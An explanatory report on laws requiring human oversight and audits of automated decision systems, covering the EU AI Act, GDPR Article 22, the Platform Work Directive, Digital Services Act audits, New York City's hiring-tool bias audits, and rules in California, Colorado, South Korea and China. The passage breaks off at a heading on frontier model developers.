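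The employer must assign trained recruiters who have the authority to change a ranking, tell applicants that it uses the tool, and keep the logs for at least six months. If it also ranks its own staff for promotion, it must first tell them and their representatives. A private employer that provides no public services does not have to assess the impact on fundamental rights.

Suppose the tool ranks people with employment gaps lower, and most of them are women who took time off to care for children. A recruiter might correct a few rankings without noticing the pattern. If someone at the employer counts the results and sees the pattern, the employer has to consider whether to suspend the tool and whether this is a serious incident. The software company might also discover the problem through post-market monitoring, if employers send it their data. The Act does not guarantee that anyone else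 will check if neither the employer nor the software company does.

If the company makes a change to the tool that affects its compliance and was not foreseen in the first assessment, it must repeat the conformity assessment, which it again carries out itself.

### A face recognition system

A second company sells cameras that compare the faces of people entering a stadium with a list of banned supporters. Suppose the operator is private and other laws, such as the GDPR, allow this use. The system performs remote biometric identification, so stricter rules apply to it than to the hiring tool.

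If the company has not fully applied harmonised standards, it must use a notified body. The notified body approves the company's quality management system, examines the documentation and may test the software on photographs of its own. It then issues a certificate valid for up to four years and carries out periodic audits at the company's offices. It can check that the software asks for two confirmations and records who gave them, but Annex VII does not require it to observe the guards at the stadium.

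On match day, 40,000 people walk past the cameras. If the system wrongly matches one person in 1,000, it produces 40 false alerts. Suppose a guard who compares the two photographs wrongly confirms 10% of these. With one guard, the stadium would turn away four innocent people per match. If two guards both had to confirm each alert, and their errors were independent, it would turn away two innocent people every five matches.

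The benefit depends on the two guards checking separately, as the rule requires. If the second guard sees the first one's answer and agrees, the figure stays at four. Even guards who work separately may make the same mistake when two people look very alike, so the real figure would probably be somewhere in between. The rule also does nothing about banned supporters whom the system fails to match, because the system produces no alert for anyone to confirm.

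The safeguards change if the police use the same software to find a robbery suspect in recorded footage. The market surveillance authority carries out the conformity assessment instead of the notified body, and national law may remove the need for a second person to confirm each match. But Article 26 generally requires the police to request authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime. They may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the system's output. They must document each use in the case file and report every year on their use of such systems to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. These reports give outsiders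 a regular view of how the police use a high-risk system, although the police write the reports themselves. The Act does not require such reports from the stadium or the employer.

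## Other laws that require a person in automated decisions

The AI Act's oversight duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, but other laws already require organisations to involve a person in some automated decisions. Most of these laws apply to any software that makes decisions about people, whether or not it is AI.

| Law | What triggers the duty | When the person acts | What counts as real involvement |
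|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision with no meaningful human part in it | Before the decision, or afterwards on request if an exception applies | Article 22 has no definition; regulators look for authority, competence and a review of all relevant data |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision with no meaningful human part in it | Usually afterwards, on request | "Meaningful" involvement, considering how far the decision relies on profiling |
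| EU Platform Work Directive | A decision that an automated system takes or supports | Before a platform suspends or closes an account; afterwards for contested decisions | Overseers need competence, training and authority to override |
| California privacy regulations | Technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making | Before the decision, or afterwards on appeal | A three-part definition |
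| California SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity | Before the decision | A licensed clinician considers the patient's own records |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Supplying "high-impact" AI | While the system is in use | No detailed definition |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology that materially influences an important decision | After an adverse outcome | "Meaningful" review |

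### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a benefit or a loan would usually qualify. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions: the organisation needs the automated decision for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. A law that permits automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

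A human can therefore take part at two points. If a caseworker really decides each application before the letter goes out, Article 22 does not apply. Otherwise the agency needs one of the exceptions, and usually has to provide a person afterwards for applicants who ask. Many will not ask, since a survey by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had this right, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

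In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

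The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost everyone with a poor score. The judges also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the lender's decision counted, SCHUFA could say the lender was responsible, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

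The judgment does not specify how much reliance is "strong". It also concerned two separate companies, so it does not directly settle cases where caseworkers sign the recommendations of their own agency's software. The court's reasoning would still make it harder for an agency to argue that its decisions are not automated if its caseworkers almost never depart from those recommendations. The EDPS also advises treating such a system as automatic, though it does not offer this advice as an interpretation of the law.

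Regulators have since applied Article 22 to other kinds of scoring. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

### The Uber fine

The AP fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It automatically suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, explains that the suspensions and closures counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The decisions were significant because drivers with blocked accounts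 could not earn money through Uber.

The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), Uber has stopped both practices and appealed the fine. The appeal could take years, and companies sometimes win. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled by courts or were still being challenged.

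The fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, which shows how expensive it can be to have no reviewer. The case gives less guidance to a company whose employees glance at each suspension before confirming it. The fine came six years after the CNIL received the drivers' complaint in 2020. A person who checked the suspensions before they took effect could have prevented some of the drivers' lost income.

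### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. An organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision, so a loan applicant could no longer argue that a bank with plenty of loan officers does not need to automate its refusals. The digital rights group EDRi objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

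The proposal is not yet law. It was part of the same package as the AI Act amendments, which the EU split off and passed first, according to White & Case. EDRi's later article *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft of the member states' first compromise text had dropped the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They must now negotiate with the European Parliament, and the current Article 22 applies unless the two agree to change it.

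### The British test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. For example, a manager who approves a list of rejected job applicants is less likely to be meaningfully involved if the list comes entirely from software that scores the applicants' personal data.

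The Act also reverses the usual default by allowing organisations to make significant decisions automatically in most cases, provided that they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For example, an employer could let software reject job applicants without a recruiter seeing their applications, as long as a recruiter is available to those who challenge the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

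Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. They could rule out a quick signature or accept one, so the strictness of the British test depends partly on future governments.

### Platform work

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, has more detailed rules. Much of its chapter on algorithms protects self-employed couriers and taxi drivers as well as employees. The rules apply to decisions that automated systems "support" as well as those they make, so a platform cannot avoid them by having a manager confirm the software's recommendations.

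Article 10, headed "Human oversight", requires platforms to evaluate at least every two years how these decisions affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment. Workers' representatives must take part and receive the results. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which may include changing the system or no longer using it.

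This evaluation is closer to an audit than to supervision of a system in use, because it examines a period of past decisions. However, the platform carries it out itself, and the directive does not require an independent auditor. An evaluation might still reveal a pattern like the one at Deliveroo. In 2020 a Bologna court ruled that the company's system unlawfully penalised riders who missed shifts, even if they were ill or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

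Article 10 also requires platforms to employ enough people for oversight, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. A similar rule would have given some protection to the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged them from overriding decisions.

Another paragraph of Article 10 requires a human to decide whether to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. If a platform suspends a courier's account, Article 11 requires it to give written reasons no later than the day of the suspension and provide a contact person who can discuss the decision. The courier can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the suspension infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

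The courier still loses income while waiting for the reply, so the rule on who suspends an account matters. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported, and the directive does not cover Texas, but they suggest that automated suspensions are often wrong.

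The directive does not specify how carefully the human must consider a suspension. A platform could assign one employee to confirm hundreds a day and argue that a human being took each decision. National courts will probably have to decide whether that is enough.

### Four states met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to a Hungarian report based on a survey by the news site EUobserver (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). A day earlier, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted the same countries except Lithuania.

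Haász adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and that Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. According to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), Germany had not published a draft law by late September, although the upper house of its parliament had asked the government for one.

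The delay matters because a worker generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it. A courier in Berlin who loses an account this month can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, but may first have to prove that no human was meaningfully involved. The EU Court of Justice can fine states that miss such deadlines, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for implementing a directive on whistleblowers late.

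### California's two approaches

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and businesses must comply with them from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in decisions about employment, lending, housing, education and healthcare. A business is outside the rules if it has real human involvement, which requires a reviewer to do all of the following:

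- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

If the reviewer falls short on any of these, the business must tell people before it uses the technology and explain on request how the technology reached a decision about them. It must also let them opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. There are also separate exceptions for hiring and allocating work, if the technology works for its purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully.

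The same package of regulations requires many larger businesses to have yearly cybersecurity audits. These check how well a business protects personal data, so an auditor could approve its passwords and encryption without finding out whether anyone reviews its automated refusals.

SB 1120, a California law in force since January 2025, sets a narrower and stricter rule for health insurers. An insurer may use AI or other software to help review requests for treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make those decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own medical history. The software can still approve treatment by itself. SB 1120 also requires insurers to periodically review how their software performs and to let state regulators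 inspect it.

Requiring a licensed doctor to make the decision does not guarantee a careful review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures. The doctors were qualified and authorised to decide, so SB 1120's additional requirements on what a reviewer must consider are important.

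### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies that supply "high-impact" AI, or products and services based on it, to have people manage and supervise it. High-impact AI includes systems used in healthcare, hiring, loan assessment and public services. The companies must also plan for risks, protect users, explain results as far as technically feasible and keep records of these measures.

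The duty resembles Article 14 of the EU AI Act more than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it covers the system as a whole and does not guarantee that a human looks at each decision. The Korean law has no detailed test of whether supervision is real. Fines cannot exceed 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government planned not to impose them for at least the first year.

Since March 2024, South Korea's privacy law has let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or ask for an explanation of it. As in Europe, a company may therefore benefit from showing that a human took part in the decision.

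### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado passed one of the first broad state laws on AI, SB 24-205, in May 2024, but it never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state postponed it from February to June 2026 and that, after a federal lawsuit, the attorney general promised not to enforce it. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it. The new law will apply to decisions from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

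SB 26-189 covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about matters such as employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and government benefits. Organisations must tell people that they use it. After an adverse outcome, they must also explain the technology's role and offer an opportunity for meaningful human review (DLA Piper, 2026). Having a person sign off does not by itself exempt an organisation, because the technology may still have influenced the decision.

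The change also removed duties that resembled auditing. The old law required organisations to take reasonable care and to assess the impact of their systems every year. The new law requires neither, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Colorado kept a way to correct individual decisions but no longer requires the yearly assessments that might have revealed patterns across those decisions.

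*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the US privacy group EPIC, points out that the right to human review applies only in some cases and that many industries are exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so people cannot sue under it. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation.

### Why organisations add a nominal reviewer

If a law applies only to decisions made without human involvement, an organisation can try to avoid it by adding a person who does very little. Suppose a law lets the benefits agency automate its 4,000 monthly refusals if it offers a human review to anyone who asks. If 5% of refused applicants ask and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 50 hours a month. Checking every refusal properly before it goes out would take 1,000 hours, but a clerk who spends ten seconds signing each one would need only about 11.

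If the law accepted the clerk's signature as human involvement, the agency's cheapest option would also be the worst for applicants. They would lose the right to a proper review afterwards and gain almost nothing from the clerk. The agency could also mislead them by saying that a person had decided their case.

### How regulators and courts have responded

EU data protection authorities warned in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 that an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, so the clerk's signature would not count.

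The AP consulted on more detailed guidance in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). PPC Land reports that the draft required reviewers to have real authority to overrule an algorithm and to use it when warranted. The final version also requires them to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). At the benefits agency, a caseworker could not meet this standard just by rereading the income figure the system had used, but would have to check whether it included something that should not count, such as a one-off insurance payout.

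In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court treated the deactivations as automated because Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. The company is better placed than a driver to provide this evidence, because it can record how long an employee spends on a file and the driver has no way to know.

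California's definition gives investigators more specific criteria to check. The caseworkers who have 3.6 minutes per refusal have the authority to change a result, and the agency could train them to interpret it. But a proper check takes 15 minutes, so they probably could not analyse all the relevant information. Although the regulations set no minimum time, the agency would have difficulty showing that the caseworkers were really involved.

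Lawmakers can also give organisations less reason to appoint a nominal reviewer. Colorado's law and the Platform Work Directive cover decisions that software influences or supports, so an organisation is not exempt just because an employee signs off on them. But organisations whose employees consider each case carefully must also meet many of the same requirements. Britain has instead made it easier to use automated decisions lawfully, which gives organisations less reason to pretend that a human was involved. However, applicants must then do more to notice and challenge decisions that may be wrong.

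These tests mostly concern what reviewers know, consider and have the power to do. An organisation can satisfy them without measuring how many errors its reviewers catch, even though experiments have found that trained people with full authority often miss errors. A regulator could ask for these measurements as evidence that human involvement is meaningful, but none of these laws expressly requires an organisation to test its reviewers with planted errors.

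## Laws that require periodic audits of platforms, hiring tools and data processing

Other laws require organisations to examine their systems at set intervals or hire an outsider to do it. The EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, New York City requires them for some hiring tools, and China requires regular audits of organisations that process personal data. The laws treat human involvement in decisions differently. An EU auditor has to check the work of the staff who supervise users' complaints. A New York employer can avoid the audit by giving a recruiter enough influence over the decision. China requires audits regardless of who makes the decision.

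### How the EU's platform audits work

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 37 Independent audit*, requires a yearly audit covering all the duties in Chapter III that apply to the platform. These duties include letting users report illegal content, explaining how recommendation algorithms work, protecting children and assessing "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content.

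An audit firm must not have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. It can audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

The auditor gives a conclusion on each duty and an overall opinion, both of which can be positive, positive with comments or negative. Under the European Commission's audit regulation, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If an auditor checks 50 duties and a platform has an independent 6% chance of failing each one, the chance that it passes all 50 is 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. A platform that meets nearly all its duties should therefore expect a negative overall opinion, so the conclusions on individual duties are more informative.

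The regulation requires auditors to test a platform's internal controls for every duty. They must also analyse information about its algorithms, but they have to test the algorithms themselves only if they have reasonable doubts or think a test is necessary. An auditor who sees no reason to test could therefore approve a recommendation system without running it. The regulation's introductory recitals call for more testing, including simulations and adversarial tests, but they are not binding.

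A platform whose audit opinion is not fully positive has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to adopt an implementation report. It can reject a recommendation, but must explain why and describe any other measures it has taken to fix the problem. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, as law professor Steve Peers explains.

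In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, and Roblox and Reddit to its list of very large platforms. A newly listed service's first audit covers a period that starts four months after the Commission notifies the service, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that start date. ChatGPT's first report should therefore be ready by about December 2027.

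### What the auditors concluded

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG is itself one of the auditors.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Share of conclusions on individual duties that were negative | 11% | 6% |

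Compact's earlier *From regulation to reality* counted 18 negative reports out of 19 in the first round. The difference probably comes from the two reports without an overall opinion. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes that every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion.

In the second round, only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion, while Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of them. Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, and the pornography site XNXX had not published reports by December 2025.

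The duty platforms failed most often was to tell people, without undue delay, what the platform decided about content they reported as illegal and how they can challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of platforms a negative conclusion on this duty in 2025.

KPMG sees steady improvement between the two rounds. The fall from 11% to 6% is encouraging, but four platforms were new to the second round, and the percentages exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If auditors avoid reaching conclusions on the most disputed duties, the remaining results will look better than a platform's overall record.

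*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that the third round was incomplete because some platforms had yet to publish. Pornhub, which had published, again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the platform non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

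### How the verdicts compare with the Commission's findings

Pornhub's auditor agreed with EU officials, who had called for age verification. For other platforms, the auditors' conclusions often can't be compared with the Commission's, because the auditors declined to judge the matters the Commission was investigating.

In the first round, auditors withheld conclusions on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* The Commission later acted against all four:

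- It fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.
- In July 2026 it found that Facebook and Instagram broke the Act through addictive features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay, as reported in MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). The auditor had given neither service an overall opinion in 2025.
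- It accused TikTok the same month of failing to meet safety standards for minors, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

Facebook and Instagram must also make it easier to report illegal content, as Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) reported on 3 December. The European Commission has also made a preliminary finding against Temu over illegal products, announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

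The social network X is the clearest case of disagreement. FTI audited it in the first round and, unlike other auditors, gave conclusions on matters under investigation. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, content moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X also claimed it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not give FTI that assessment.

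X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO, which reached no conclusion on the matters the Commission was investigating.

KPMG counted no negative conclusions on individual duties in BDO's report, but the report's overall opinion was negative because of the number of open investigations. This seems to conflict with the audit regulation, which bases a negative opinion on at least one negative conclusion. On 5 December 2025, about a week after the second-round reports began to appear, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules.

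### The criticism and the auditors' reply

Albert objects that auditors gave no opinion where an independent one was most needed. Investigations and appeals can take years, and a platform could go without an audit opinion on its most serious problems throughout.

The auditors were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes BDO, Deloitte, EY and KPMG. They say they withheld opinions because the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects they also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them, and cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the law allows them to withhold opinions in this way.

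The auditors' reason is somewhat persuasive for open-ended duties, such as whether a platform has done enough about risks to elections, but less so for factual ones. Whether X could produce a document does not depend on the Commission's files. The regulation lets auditors withhold a conclusion if they cannot reach reasonable assurance, but they must explain why. An open investigation does not by itself prevent them from gathering evidence.

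Albert also criticises the audits for mostly checking procedures. For example, platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact. At least three first-round auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed. Three firms carried out 17 of the 19 audits, and Albert thinks they brought habits from financial auditing. But the duties were new and had no settled benchmarks, so a stricter auditor would have had to invent a standard.

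Even cautious audit reports make some new information public. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts the platforms' own compliance benchmarks among the useful disclosures. Researchers can at least challenge the benchmarks they consider too easy.

### An audit that covers human oversight

Platforms use software to remove posts and suspend accounts, and Article 20 of the Act lets users complain about these decisions. A platform may not decide these complaints solely by automated means, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

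This is a form of human oversight, although it usually begins after the post has been removed. It is also one of the Chapter III duties that auditors check every year. The Act therefore sends an outside auditor to examine the overseers at their employer, which the AI Act does not do. An auditor could ask how many complaints each employee handles in an hour and how often they reverse the software's decisions.

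Complaint handling was among the areas with the most negative audit conclusions in 2025. Negative conclusions on users' rights to challenge decisions and on related enforcement duties rose, which KPMG attributes to causes such as delays and weak handling of disputes. These conclusions do not show how well staff judged individual complaints.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 has applied to hiring and promotion in New York City since July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

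The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, as well as combinations such as Hispanic women. Suppose 6,000 men and 4,000 women apply for jobs, and the tool selects 1,800 of the men and 800 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 20%. To get the impact ratio for women, the auditor divides their rate by that of the group selected most often:

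20% ÷ 30% = 0.67

Women were therefore selected two-thirds as often as men. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

US regulators have long used a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination. The bias audit required by Local Law 144 measures this ratio but has no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. Discrimination law still applies, however, and a rejected applicant could use the published ratio as evidence in a lawsuit, which gives employers a reason not to publish it.

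The ratio does not account for applicants' qualifications, so it cannot show why the rates differ. The audit also does not cover age or disability. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, instead calls it a "disparate impact audit" because it measures only one kind of bias against a narrow set of groups.

### Few audits and weak enforcement

In the law's first months, *Null Compliance* looked for audits on the websites of 391 employers and found 18, or fewer than 5%. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44 reports covering 116 bias audits, but found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States.

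*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that the law had led some employers to stop using the tools, even though the city was not enforcing it. Other employers may have decided that the law did not cover them, and some may have ignored it. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell which of these explains it.

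New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing Local Law 144. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement of the law ineffective. The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

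The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and how the results were posted. All 32 companies were already known to have published audits, so neither review covered employers that had published none.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that no one reports. Without that work, the department has little basis for saying that violations are uncommon.

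Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, says that the department has more money and staff under its commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, and that businesses should expect more aggressive action across its work. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithms affect employees, but neither this law nor the department's added resources change which tools need an audit.

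### How a recruiter can remove the duty to audit

Local Law 144 covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors.

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications and lets a tool reject 8,000 of them before a recruiter sees any. The employer needs a bias audit because the tool alone decides those rejections. A second employer uses the same tool but makes its score 30% of each applicant's total, with 35% for a recruiter's reading of the CV and 35% for a written test. Because the tool's score counts for less than either of the other two criteria, this employer needs no audit unless it also uses the score to overrule its recruiters.

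The tool can still affect who gets the job. If it scores women 10 points lower than men on average, the women's total scores fall by an average of 3 points. Many women could be rejected as a result if most applicants are close to the cut-off. A biased AI influenced the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment even though they made every choice themselves.

NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes Ben Fichter, whose company has audited tools for a few dozen vendors, on employers who say the law doesn't cover their tool because it "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making". This argument stretches the rule, because a tool can substantially assist a decision without entirely replacing the recruiter. But employers make the first judgement about whether the law applies to them, and no one may ever check it. The researcher Jacob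 Metcalf said they have "almost unlimited discretion" in making it.

There is a reasonable case for limiting which hiring tools must be audited. A tool that makes the whole decision can do more damage than one that contributes a little, and auditing every piece of software a recruiter consults would be expensive. The city's first proposal would have covered most automated tools, but the final rules were narrower.

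The law lets human involvement replace an audit but sets no standard for that involvement. The recruiter does not need training, time or any record of catching errors. Even careful recruiters see one CV at a time and do not do the counting that a bias audit requires. A law could avoid this problem by requiring an audit of any tool that materially influences a decision. Colorado uses the same test for its right to human review.

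### China's personal information audits

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires organisations that process personal data to audit their compliance regularly. The law itself did not say how often. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, later issued detailed rules that took effect on 1 May 2025.

An organisation that processes the data of more than 10 million people must conduct an audit at least every two years. Organisations below that threshold choose a reasonable interval, though a separate regulation requires yearly audits of how organisations handle children's data. On a plain reading, a company that was already above the threshold in May 2025 has until about the end of April 2027 to complete its first audit.

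The organisation can use its own staff for the audit or hire an outside firm. Regulators can order an outside audit if they find serious risks, if processing may infringe the rights of many people, or if a breach affects the data of more than a million people or the sensitive data of more than 100,000. The organisation then has to send the audit report to the regulator, fix the problems and report on what it did. The same firm cannot audit an organisation more than three times in a row.

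These audits cover all of data protection, from consent to security, and the official audit guidelines include automated decisions. Auditors check whether the organisation assessed the impact of these decisions beforehand, told people about them and took steps to prevent unreasonable price differences between customers. They also check whether people can use their rights under Article 24 of the law. If an automated decision significantly affects someone's interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means.

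If a Chinese lender with 12 million customers uses software to refuse loans, customers can object to any refusal that no person considered, and an auditor must check every two years whether the lender has a working way to handle these objections. If the lender has an employee confirm each refusal, it can argue that the decisions are no longer solely automated and that customers cannot refuse them on that ground. It must still conduct the audit, because that duty depends on how many people's data it processes. By contrast, a New York employer that gives its recruiters more say may avoid both the audit and the duty to publish the results.

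China's rules on auditor independence and publication are weaker. The lender can audit itself unless a regulator orders otherwise, and it does not have to publish the report. Outsiders therefore cannot count the audit verdicts or compare them with the regulator's findings, as they can for EU platforms. Article 24 also does not define how much human involvement a decision needs before it no longer counts as "solely" automated.

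## Audit and oversight rules for developers of the most capable models

Separate laws for companies that develop the most advanced models address rare disasters rather than unfair refusals. US states first required these companies to publish their safety plans. Illinois then added a yearly audit, and a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026 would station outside examiners at the companies continuously.

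### Published plans in California and New York

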